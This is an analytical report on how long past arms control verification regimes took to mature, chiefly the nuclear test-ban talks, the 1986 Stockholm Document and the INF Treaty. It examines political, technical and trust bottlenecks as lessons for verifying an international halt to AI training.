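# How long past arms control verification regimes took to mature, and what that implies for verifying a halt to AI training

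## What is a verification regime, and when does it count as working?

Arms control is cooperation between states that are or might become enemies to limit the weapons they hold or how they use them. It is uncommon. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

A verification regime is the set of rules, people and instruments that parties to an agreement use to check each other's compliance. States have taken from months to about half a century to build one. Four regimes span most of that range: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles; the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993; the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a system of accounting, inspection and surveillance to detect the diversion of nuclear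 material to weapons; and the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory.

Some researchers have proposed international limits on artificial intelligence. One possible limit is a training halt, an agreed stop to all AI training (the computation that creates or changes an AI model) or to all training above a stated amount of computation. States would have to verify compliance with a halt, as they do with arms control agreements. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, used the nuclear record as a case study for agreements on AI and concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verification would be no worse than ones states had already managed. The older regimes can help to estimate how long that preparation might take, once it is clear what to measure.

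### Why one state wants to look and the other refuses

A state that keeps its promise to disarm while a rival secretly arms may lose more than it would have spent on weapons. So before it limits itself, it asks to see what the rival is doing. The rival has a reason to refuse, because inspectors looking for banned missiles also see the base's layout and weak points.

The great powers faced this problem between the two world wars, as *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes. France would not accept broad limits on arms without inspections, because nothing else could assure it that Germany remained militarily weaker. Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose weaknesses in its own forces. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the construction of capital ships (the largest warships), which foreign spies could reliably track without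 inspections.

Coe and Vaynman formally model one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. The first state complies as long as its expected loss from being discovered is at least as large as the expected gain from arming minus the cost. Inspection raises the chance of discovery and so makes the first state's promise not to arm easier to believe. But inspection can also give the watching state information that would help it in a war, and past some point that state does better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. If deterring cheating requires more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, however much money one would save both states.

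### What the parties use to check

Verification normally starts with declarations, which are each party's own reports of the items and sites the agreement covers, such as how many missiles of each type it has at each base. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the simple example of a treaty that requires troop cuts of 10 per cent a year for five years. A party that declares 35,000 soldiers at the start must then report a matching decline each year, and the other parties can compare each report with what they find out for themselves.

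Much of what they find out comes from national technical means, the satellites, sensors and other intelligence of its own that a state uses to check compliance from outside. The United States and Russia would run these systems with or without a treaty. Because the same equipment serves many purposes besides arms control, negotiators have tended to leave the term undefined, and UNIDIR notes that the term is also a euphemism for everything an intelligence service can collect.

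A treaty may provide for on-site inspections to check things that can't be seen from outside. Routine inspections follow a schedule or some other predictable pattern and imply no suspicion. Challenge inspections are the most contentious kind, because a party demands them at a site where it suspects a violation. In treaties with many members, a governing body usually has a say before a challenge inspection goes ahead. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection proceeds unless that body votes to stop it; under a "green light" rule, it proceeds only if the body votes in favour. The green light rule makes it easier for a violator to keep inspectors out, because the inspection is blocked if the vote falls short of a majority. Even a state with no right to refuse an inspection can stall over visas, equipment and transport. UNIDIR found that, at least up to 2003, parties had seldom demanded challenge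 inspections and had not abused the right to do so.

Managed access, the usual compromise over secrets, is a set of rules that lets the inspected side shield sensitive things while still answering the inspectors' question. Staff may cover a machine that has nothing to do with the treaty, switch off certain computers, or admit inspectors only to rooms the inspectors have picked at random.

Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the United States Congress, divides a verification regime into five parts: treaty wording, monitoring, data analysis, evaluation and dispute resolution. She describes evaluation as essentially political. Analysts give leaders incomplete evidence, and the treaty's wording may not quite fit the case. Leaders then judge whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it matters.

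### The standard for "working"

No verification regime detects every violation. UNIDIR's test is whether a regime has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. Whether a violation is significant depends on the weapon and on relations between the parties. Hiding a few nuclear warheads might qualify, for example, but hiding a few rifles would not.

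American officials in the 1970s used much the same standard when they called a treaty "adequately verifiable". The Reagan administration thought this too lax, Woolf writes, because Soviet violations with no military effect could still harm the United States politically. It asked for "effective verification", which would also detect smaller violations. In practice the two standards were similar. Paul Nitze, an adviser and negotiator under Reagan, defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988 by expressing "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not field a militarily meaningful force without the United States detecting some sign of it.

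Officials make judgements of this sort before the regime has caught anyone, so they are forecasts. The IAEA's record shows the risk of relying on them. Its early safeguards concentrated on the nuclear sites that states had declared, and Baker found that they repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, despite regular inspections. It therefore makes sense to distinguish an operating regime from a mature one. A regime starts operating with its first inspection, and it is mature when it inspects routinely and has shown that it can detect a serious, concealed violation.

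The second half of that definition is demanding, perhaps unfairly so for some regimes, because a regime whose parties all comply has no cheating to detect. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear regimes, but he also found at most a few known attempts at serious violation, all of which those regimes detected. That record is good, but the sample is small and would not include undiscovered violations.

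### Six dates

The history of a regime can be reduced to six dates:

1. First proposal: a government puts forward the idea of the agreement or of its inspections.
2. Start of talks: negotiators begin to bargain over a text.
3. Signature: governments sign the finished text.
4. Entry into force: the signed agreement becomes legally binding on its parties.
5. First inspection: inspectors make their first visit, or their first flight, under the agreement itself.
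6. First shown ability to detect concealment: the regime gives its first proof that it can uncover a serious violation that a party has hidden.

Some treaties enter into force, and so bind their parties, on the day they are signed. More often, a set number of states must first ratify the treaty, that is, give formal consent at home, commonly through a vote in the legislature. The wait can be indefinite. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and much of its worldwide network of sensors is running, but it has still not entered into force. Until it does, nobody can carry out the on-site inspections it provides for (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*).

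The fifth date excludes trial inspections, which states often hold during the negotiations or before entry into force to test procedures and equipment. A trial shows that a method can work among volunteers, but not that a host will admit inspectors when it is legally required to, as it is from the first inspection under the agreement.

Six dates give fifteen possible intervals, so how long a regime took depends on which interval is measured. Based on the dates in the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* and *Open Skies Flights Begin*, Open Skies took 47 years from President Eisenhower's proposal in 1955 to the first flight under the treaty in 2002, or 13 years from President Bush's revival of the idea in 1989. The longer figure includes the time the idea took to become acceptable as well as the time it then took to put into practice. An estimate of how fast inspectors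 could start work once leaders have agreed should start at signature, or perhaps at the start of serious talks, which gives a much smaller number. The count has to run to the sixth date to show when the regime could be relied on.

### Three kinds of bottleneck

The length of an interval does not show why the parties waited. The delays fall into three kinds. A technical bottleneck is a delay that occurred because an instrument, a procedure, trained staff or an organisation did not yet exist. A political bottleneck is one that occurred because leaders or legislatures did not want the agreement, or were still bargaining over it or ratifying it. A trust bottleneck is one that occurred because a party feared that inspectors would spy, or that the other side would cheat despite inspection.

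We can tell these causes of delay apart by asking whether the delay would still have occurred if the necessary instrument had existed, if leaders had wanted the deal, or if nobody had feared spying or undetected cheating.

Building an agency and training its staff counts as technical here, even though governments pay for the work and quarrel over who will run it. A state that wants the treaty and trusts the other parties still has to wait while somebody hires inspectors, buys their equipment and rehearses their procedures. If a parliament withholds the money because it dislikes the treaty, that part of the delay is political.

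The three kinds often occur together. In the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on placing surplus weapons material under international inspection. Ordinary measurements would have revealed sensitive data, so the parties developed a system with an "information barrier", which let inspectors confirm key characteristics of the material without seeing the underlying data. They still had to work out how to authenticate the equipment so that everyone could trust its readings. According to Mayhew and colleagues, unsolved technical questions and a loss of political momentum held the project back. The secrecy problem passes the test twice and so had two causes, because it would have gone away if nobody had feared spying or if the barrier had already existed.

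In the opposite case, leaders do not want a treaty and the instruments are also missing. Supplying only the political will or only the instruments would change nothing, so the answer to each question, taken alone, is no. The best evidence is then the order in which the two obstacles were removed and how soon inspection began after the second.

What governments said at the time is weaker evidence of what blocked an agreement than it seems. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives an example from the arms talks that began in 1969. President Nixon told his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet side proposed a ban on missiles with multiple, separately aimed warheads. Smith later wrote that Nixon must have known the condition had little or no chance of acceptance. If Smith was right,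 the apparent trust bottleneck over inspectors was at least partly a political one, because Nixon would not have welcomed Soviet agreement to inspection.

Scholars also disagree about how separate political delays are from trust delays. Earlier studies of arms control mostly treated domestic politics as the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics causes so much trouble only because inspection is so risky, which leads each side to refuse the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. On that view, many political delays are indirectly trust delays. This probably explains some cases better than others, since safer inspection will not persuade a leader who simply wants more weapons.

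The kinds also differ in whether progress lasts. SIPRI's study held that "a technical problem once solved is never unsolved", while political progress can reverse almost overnight. The claim about technical problems is truer of instruments than of people's expertise. In April 2026, after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired, Mayhew and colleagues warned that stalled talks could reduce the capacity of future negotiators.

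## Why did the Soviet Union refuse inspectors for decades and then admit them?

Coe and Vaynman found that fear of what inspectors might learn played a part in nearly every Cold War negotiation between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet refusal was not total. Soviet delegates accepted the principle of inspection in 1958, and their government twice offered about three inspections a year before withdrawing the offer. Still, it was August 1987 before American officers inspected a Soviet military exercise under an agreement between the two sides.

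### The experts' agreement of 1958

Alarm about radioactive fallout led the American and Soviet governments to discuss a ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first and set up controls later, arguing that inspectors who came before a treaty would only help American espionage. The United States wanted the controls first because it thought a closed society could test in secret. In July 1958 the two sides and their allies sent scientists to a Conference of Experts in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect violations of a ban.

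The scientists soon agreed that sound waves, radio signals and debris would reveal explosions in the air or the oceans. A deep underground explosion sends out only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The scientists accepted just one way of telling the two apart. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so every distant station should first record the ground moving up, whereas an earthquake makes the ground move down first at some stations. The method works only if several stations pick up that first movement clearly.

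The argument was therefore about how many stations to build. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110, while two American physicists calculated that about 650 were needed to identify 90 per cent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion (1,000 tons of TNT). William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted his plan, which would leave between 20 and 100 events a year unexplained and so require visits to the sites.

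In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference for the CIA, Scoville described the acceptance of such visits as perhaps the most important Soviet concession. The Soviet delegates had also agreed to 15 to 20 control posts on their territory, each with at least 30 staff, and to occasional flights over it by Soviet aircraft carrying foreign observers. Many of the American delegates had arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union planned to test in secret under a weak control system. By the end, everyone on the Western side who discussed this with Scoville had changed their mind. The Soviet scientists had pressed for a system that could detect one-kiloton explosions, which a country planning to cheat would have had little reason to request.

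The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. The Western side wanted an inspection of every suspicious event that the stations could not explain. The Soviet side wanted a control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. That would have made inspections even easier to block than under a "green light" vote.

The technical agreement itself soon broke down. It rested on data from a single contained underground test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier explosion of 1957. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that new tests in Nevada suggested there were perhaps ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of a given size as the experts had assumed. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales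 write that by the early 1970s it was apparent that the true number was about zero.

Then Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity might produce a seismic signal 300 times weaker than normal. Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about a ban would spend money on ways to evade it.

### Three inspections or seven

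In 1960 the United States proposed a quota under which inspectors would visit about 30 per cent of the unexplained events. Its officials thought this would be enough to deter cheating and expected it to mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The two sides then bargained over the number for three years.

| Date | Soviet position on yearly inspections in the Soviet Union | American position |
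|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Accepted in principle, subject to a veto | One for every unexplained event |
| Early 1960 | No quota | About 20 |
| March 1961 | 3 | 20 |
| March to August 1962 | None | 12 to 20, then an unstated lower number |
| December 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| April 1963 | 3 | 7 |
| July 1963 | None | Still required for a ban on underground tests |

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev renewed his offer after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, apparently thinking that he was accepting an American figure. According to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four inspections a year. Dean told Kennedy that the only figure he had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy had hoped that Khrushchev would respond to this reduction by raising his own number.

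By August 1962 American research had cut the expected number of unexplained events in the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 a year, at the size that the 1960 proposal covered. If one of 15 such events was a secret test and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would give them a one in five chance of going to the right place, and seven would give them almost an even chance. But the American rule of 1960, to inspect 30 per cent of the events, would now have called for only three to five inspections, close to what Khrushchev was offering. This comparison makes his offer look a little better than it was, because the United States now wanted to ban smaller tests as well, which would have added to the number of unexplained events.

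Finding the right place would not have proved a violation either. Scoville expected inspectors to look for recently used mine shafts and other traces of a test, and thought they might have to drill many hundreds of feet for radioactive material to get proof.

In a joint letter to Khrushchev (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said the two sides had to agree on how inspectors would work as well as on the number of inspections. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and thought the rest would follow easily, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to settle most of the rest first. Politics was an obstacle as well as distrust. Richards and Zavales judge that even with an agreed number, a comprehensive ban probably lacked the votes it needed in the American Senate.

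Khrushchev ended the bargaining on 15 July 1963, when he told Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, that he would not accept a single inspection. Harriman assured him that the United States did not intend to spy, and Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that he suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, and that Khrushchev replied it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

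Khrushchev was willing to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water because this required no inspectors. Kennedy had told Harriman to settle for this partial ban if he could not get a full one. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, does not mention verification, and each side relied on its national technical means. The treaty left out underground tests because the United States would not ban them without inspections and the Soviet Union would not allow inspections. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

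### What inspectors could have given away

Coe and Vaynman's theory can account for both the ban that succeeded and the one that failed. Their model gives the condition under which a deal can hold without inspectors. In simplified notation it is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A cheat pays k for a secret weapons programme that succeeds with probability λ in any given period. Success would leave the cheat better off by G than getting caught. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating. S is the most that the deal can be worth to the cheat. The cheat forfeits the deal if the programme succeeds, since the new weapon is then obvious, or if it fails and the rival's own intelligence detects it, which has probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future.

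For tests in the atmosphere τ was high, so the two sides could do without inspectors. For small underground tests τ was low, so a ban needed inspectors, but the two sides could not agree on the number of visits. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

There is good evidence that Khrushchev saw inspection as a military danger. In July 1962 he spent five hours with the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, and kept returning to the U-2, the American spy plane. He objected to a plan for inspecting Soviet territory zone by zone because he had only a limited number of rocket bases, and the Americans could arrange to inspect them all. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meetings, Thompson concluded that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but that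 "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness". Britain had resisted inspections between the world wars for the same reason.

Kennedy offered to guard against spying by accepting any reasonable security measures on the inspectors' journey, as long as the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place and could inspect it freely. But he conceded that a suspicious event might occur near a sensitive military installation, and he had no specific remedy for that.

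Some Soviet objections are harder to explain as fear for military secrets. In February 1959, according to the news report *Deadlock at Geneva* in Papers Past, the chief Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, opposed international staffing of control posts even in India, Sweden and Mexico, where foreign staff would have seen no Soviet bases. The Soviet Union apparently also doubted that an international staff would be impartial, and better protection for secrets would not have removed that doubt.

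The theory also fits the timing poorly. In 1962 Thompson correctly told Khrushchev that secrecy was a wasting asset. By the early 1970s American satellites could monitor missile silos well enough for the two countries to limit them without inspectors. Much of what Khrushchev had hoped to hide was now visible, but Soviet leaders kept opposing intrusive inspection for more than another decade.

### The reversal of 1986

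Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In January 1986 he publicly accepted on-site inspection as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. In May the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, to set up seismic stations near the two countries' main test sites. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan.

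Khrushchev had been willing to accept three sealed automatic stations in 1963, but Gorbachev's government let foreign scientists bring in and operate their own instruments. The scientists' stations count as a trial, because they did not check compliance with any treaty and the Soviet Union had a propaganda reason to welcome them, having suspended its own tests in 1985 while the United States continued.

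The Stockholm Document of September 1986 obliged thirty-five states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, to give advance notice of large military exercises in Europe. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, which the host had no right to refuse. The host had to let the inspectors in within 36 hours of the request, and they then had 48 hours to do their work. The host could keep them out of sensitive installations and did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, the same number that Khrushchev had offered for nuclear tests.

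The document was a political commitment, not a treaty, so no legislature had to ratify it, and it took effect on 1 January 1987. At the end of that August, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The negotiations had taken two years and eight months, and this first inspection came eleven months after they ended and 29 years after the Soviet experts in Geneva had accepted the principle.

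### Why Moscow changed its mind

Gorbachev's own policy fits the timing best. Drawing on memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings, Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders came to believe the generals were resisting inspectors mostly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. The leaders thought inspectors might embarrass the armed forces but would hardly change the balance of power. Memoirs by reformers may well be unfair to the generals they overruled. Still, this account explains how the policy could change so fast when Soviet bases and weapons had not.

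The Soviet reversal also exposes a limit of Coe and Vaynman's theory. The leaders' estimate of the danger changed, but the model takes the danger as given. It can explain why a deal became possible after the reassessment, but not the reassessment itself, which came from a change of leader and a quarrel between politicians and soldiers. That is domestic politics, which Coe and Vaynman otherwise treat as secondary.

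Economic strain is a weaker explanation because it was not new, and Khrushchev refused inspectors even though he wanted the savings from disarmament. He complained to Harriman at the start of their 1963 meeting that military spending limited what countries could do with their economies. A year earlier he had told Thompson that with disarmament the Soviet seven-year plan would probably take only five years. A struggling economy still makes an agreement more valuable, which in the model means a larger S, and Gorbachev may have accepted more risk for that reason.

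Although it is often mentioned as a cause, the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 cannot have started the change, because Gorbachev had publicly accepted inspection three months earlier. Soviet officials said nothing in public about the accident until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout, which showed that secrecy could be both harmful and futile. This may have weakened the remaining opposition to inspection before the Stockholm agreement.

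Another suggestion is that Gorbachev called an American bluff. In the early 1980s, in the talks that later produced the INF Treaty, the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere". American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections on their own territory. Coe and Vaynman quote even experts who usually favoured arms control as worrying about "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities", and the CIA recommended having no inspections at all. Part of the American demand had evidently been easy to make because the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. This explains why the United States retreated to more limited inspections, which made acceptance safer for Moscow, but not why Gorbachev was ready to accept inspectors in the first place.

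Vaynman adds another reason the Americans wanted inspectors so much just as relations were improving. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in a deal. Political upheaval in the rival country makes it less sure, so an agreement becomes worth trying, but only with intensive monitoring in case the rival does cheat. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

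### Technology and the politics of "adequate"

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that a technology affects the chances of agreement through two features: how easily an outsider can tell military from civil use, and how far the two uses share the same industry and sites. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, illustrates this with missile silos, which are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets. Inspectors have to look much more closely at a fermenter than at a silo, and they see much more that has nothing to do with weapons.

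One part of the test-ban dispute fits this well. The United States wanted to set off nuclear explosions for seismic research and other peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union objected that such explosions could also help develop weapons, and the American Defense Department did plan to study weapons effects with some of them. In 1961 the United States offered to seek a law that would let Soviet experts look inside the devices. The Stockholm Document fits too, since large exercises take place in the open and inspectors can watch them without entering a factory.

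The main difficulty in 1963, though, was telling a bomb from an earthquake, which has nothing to do with civil industry. Underground explosions also became no easier to separate from civil activity between 1963 and 1986. Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains which weapons are hard to inspect better than it explains when a government will accept inspections.

In Daley's summary, Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that technical evidence limits what people can plausibly claim, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Opponents of a treaty can also exploit real uncertainty by insisting on the worst case. For example, Latter thought his cavity might weaken the signal by a factor of 300, while a government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. In 1962 American researchers planned a cavity for a very small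 test explosion, and the work was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that sum without starting to build the cavity, and a state that wanted to cheat would have had to do the same work in secret.

The American side of the dispute fits Gallagher's view closely, because no measurement could show that seven inspections were adequate and three were not. But evidence did affect the number of inspections the United States wanted, which fell as estimates of Soviet earthquakes fell. Her argument, at least in this form, also does little to explain why Khrushchev feared inspectors.

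Gallagher disagrees most sharply with Coe and Vaynman about the treaty's domestic opponents. Coe and Vaynman hold that such opponents matter only because inspection is risky. If so, a comprehensive ban should have become much easier to agree once fewer inspections were needed. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963, without the network that the Geneva experts had designed, but negotiators did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996. This delay counts in Gallagher's favour, but there was also the simpler obstacle that many American officials wanted to keep testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, had supported even the limited ban of 1963 only on condition that the United States maintained an extensive programme of underground tests.

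## How did the INF Treaty get from signature to inspection in seven months?

The INF Treaty was the first agreement to let American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's missile bases. Reagan and Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, and the first inspection teams landed on 1 July 1988, 206 days later. But the two governments had spent years arguing about the missiles themselves, and one important part of the inspections did not work properly until 1990.

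### Eight years to a signature

The dispute began with the SS-20, a truck-mounted Soviet missile that could carry three nuclear warheads about 5,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union started deploying it in 1977. In December 1979 the NATO allies responded with a "dual-track" decision. The United States would station 572 new missiles in Western Europe, 108 of them Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest ground-launched cruise missiles, while offering to negotiate limits on both sides. Two weeks later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Negotiations did not get going until the autumn of 1981, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspectors.

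That November Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and its older SS-4 and SS-5 missiles. The deal would have traded existing Soviet missiles for planned American ones, and Moscow refused. According to the American arms control agency's own history of the talks, circulated in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (Staples, 1988), every Soviet proposal up to 1983 would have kept a large SS-20 force in Europe and allowed no new American missiles there. In 1983 the United States offered to accept any equal ceiling between zero and 572 warheads, and Moscow rejected that too. On 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles reached their European bases, the Soviet delegation walked out. The Soviet Union started more than ten new SS-20 bases in the following year. Talks resumed on 12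 March 1985.

The agency credited this return, and the eventual treaty, to American persistence and allied solidarity. It had helped run the policy, so it was not a neutral judge, but some evidence about the Soviet side supports its view. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, indicates that the Soviet military supported the treaty because the American missiles could reach Soviet targets so quickly. The zero option therefore offered Moscow a benefit in 1987 that it had not offered in 1981.

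Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a deal at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021), they agreed that each side could keep missiles carrying a total of 100 warheads, none of them in Europe, and the Soviet side accepted intrusive on-site verification in principle. But Gorbachev would sign only if Reagan also accepted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US programme to develop missile defences, and Reagan refused.

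The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner council, dropped this condition on 26 February 1987. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev had made the strongest argument for doing so the day before, in a memorandum that was mostly about American politics. A scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and Yakovlev thought that only a major Soviet initiative could produce any agreement before Reagan left office. He also wanted good news to offset the European reaction to the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing that week. The Soviet Union announced on 28 February that it would sign a separate treaty on these missiles, and Gorbachev and Reagan signed one just over nine months later.

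Most of the eight years therefore went to settling political disputes. Better instruments would not have produced a treaty in 1983, because the two governments still disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would keep its SS-20s and whether the United States could deploy anything to match them.

### Why zero was easier to check than 100

A complete worldwide ban was much easier to verify than the 100-warhead ceiling discussed at Reykjavik would have been. Under that ceiling, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s in Asia. An American satellite photograph of one SS-20 would not have shown a violation, since the missile might have been one of the 33. The United States would have had to locate at least 34 missiles at about the same time, even though their crews could drive them around.

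If the treaty had allowed some missiles, they would have needed trained crews, storage depots, spare parts and occasional test flights, all of which could also have supported a hidden force. Under a ban, any missile, launcher or test flight anywhere after the destruction deadline is a violation. A state that hides a few missiles cannot test them, so it becomes less sure over time that they still work.

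Harahan points to another simplification. The treaty defined the banned missiles by their range, 500 to 5,500 kilometres, rather than by what they carried, so inspectors did not have to find out whether a missile had a nuclear or conventional warhead. That would have meant looking at some of the most secret equipment on the base.

On 14 April 1987 Gorbachev told George Shultz, the American secretary of state, that he would accept eliminating the shorter-range missiles as well as the longer-range ones worldwide. Shultz apparently had no instructions covering such an offer and did not take it up. NATO adopted the same position on 12 June, and Gorbachev announced it as his own in July.

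The growth of the American inspection agency is only weak evidence that ceilings on weapons take more work to verify than bans. Willford (1997) reports in *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* that the agency had 241 people at the end of 1990, when it worked almost entirely on the INF Treaty, and 517 a year later. Much of the growth came from preparing for the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which set ceilings on tanks, artillery, aircraft and other equipment. But that treaty also had 22 original members and six official languages, and covered far more equipment, which could also explain the extra work.

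### From "any time and place" to a list of sites

In March 1987 the United States added a long set of inspection demands to its draft treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that few American officials expected the Kremlin to accept all of them. Senator Dale Bumpers thought the demands would require Congress to pass a law allowing Soviet inspectors into private American factories.

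The National Security Archive recounts that Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting the principle of inspection at "any time and place". In his April meeting with Shultz, Gorbachev offered a more thorough regime than the United States was prepared to accept. The United States then scaled back its demand because officials did not want such inspections at home.

The final treaty limited inspectors to sites that the parties had listed, so neither side could search an unlisted place where it suspected hidden missiles. Roland Lajoie, who directed the American inspectors, said after the first round of inspections that this was "not an anytime/anywhere regime". The Soviet Union declared 130 sites, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the United States declared 31, at home and in five West European countries. Each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the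 first three years, then 15 and finally 10. Each could also watch the gate of one factory.

The retreat left a gap in the regime that national technical means had to cover, but it probably also saved a great deal of time. If inspectors could have gone anywhere, each government would have had to prepare every weapons laboratory, shipyard and intelligence site for a possible visit. With a fixed list, the Americans could rehearse at each of their listed sites before a Soviet inspector arrived.

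### Seven months of preparation

| Date | Step | Days after signature |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty | 0 |
| 15 January 1988 | Reagan orders the creation of an inspection agency | 38 |
| 26 January | The Defense Department founds the On-Site Inspection Agency | 49 |
| 8 February | The agency's first 40 staff start work | 62 |
| 9 March | Technical talks begin in Moscow | 92 |
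| 7 April | Mock inspections begin | 121 |
| 27 May | The American Senate approves the treaty | 171 |
| 1 June | The treaty enters into force | 176 |
| 1 July | The first inspection teams arrive | 206 |
| Late March 1990 | The X-ray machine at Votkinsk starts routine work | About 840 |

**December.** American planning began a week before the signature, when the White House instructed a ten-person military task force under Brigadier General Eugene Daniel. Daniel recalled that he had no money, no people and no structure, only the concept in the treaty. His team first had to decide who should run the inspections. The government's arms control agency had 188 employees, while the Defense Department had 3.3 million people and could lend some of them at once. The task force chose the Defense Department because it thought the department could set up an organisation within 90 days. The State Department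 and the arms control agency wanted larger roles, but the White House settled the matter before the end of the month.

In January, the remaining dispute was whether to put the inspectors in an existing defence agency, which already had offices and accountants, or create a new one. Daniel and the senior military staff feared that a subordinate office would lose out when competing for staff and money. Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, and Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior military officer, agreed to a separate agency. Reagan's directive and the agency's founding charter followed, eleven days apart.

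Lajoie, a general who spoke Russian and had served as an attaché in Moscow, took charge on 1 February. A week later about 40 people joined him in a vacant office at Coast Guard headquarters in Washington. Some experts expected the Senate to approve the treaty so quickly that inspections could start on 1 May, less than 90 days away. Lajoie thought there was no time for a full training programme, so he interviewed and chose each of the 20 team leaders himself. "If I picked good people, I could just rely on their judgment," he told Harahan.

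He could do this because the armed forces already had most of the people he needed. The team leaders were officers, most with at least 15 years of service. The first recruits also included Russian linguists, former attachés, officers from the American missile units that the treaty would abolish, and some who had helped negotiate it. By mid-March the agency had identified 200 inspectors.

The treaty's negotiators had deliberately left many practical questions out of the text, such as visas, flight call signs and the format of messages. In March, American and Soviet officials settled more than a hundred of them in three meetings, each a week long, in Moscow, Washington and Vienna. They agreed on standard cameras and measuring equipment, and on an inspector's right to carry a notebook, a torch and a compass. Inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles, so their work required very little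 new technology.

*Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that the two powers also needed their allies' consent, because many of the missiles were in other countries. Lajoie and his staff travelled to Europe to explain how they would transport and escort Soviet officers there.

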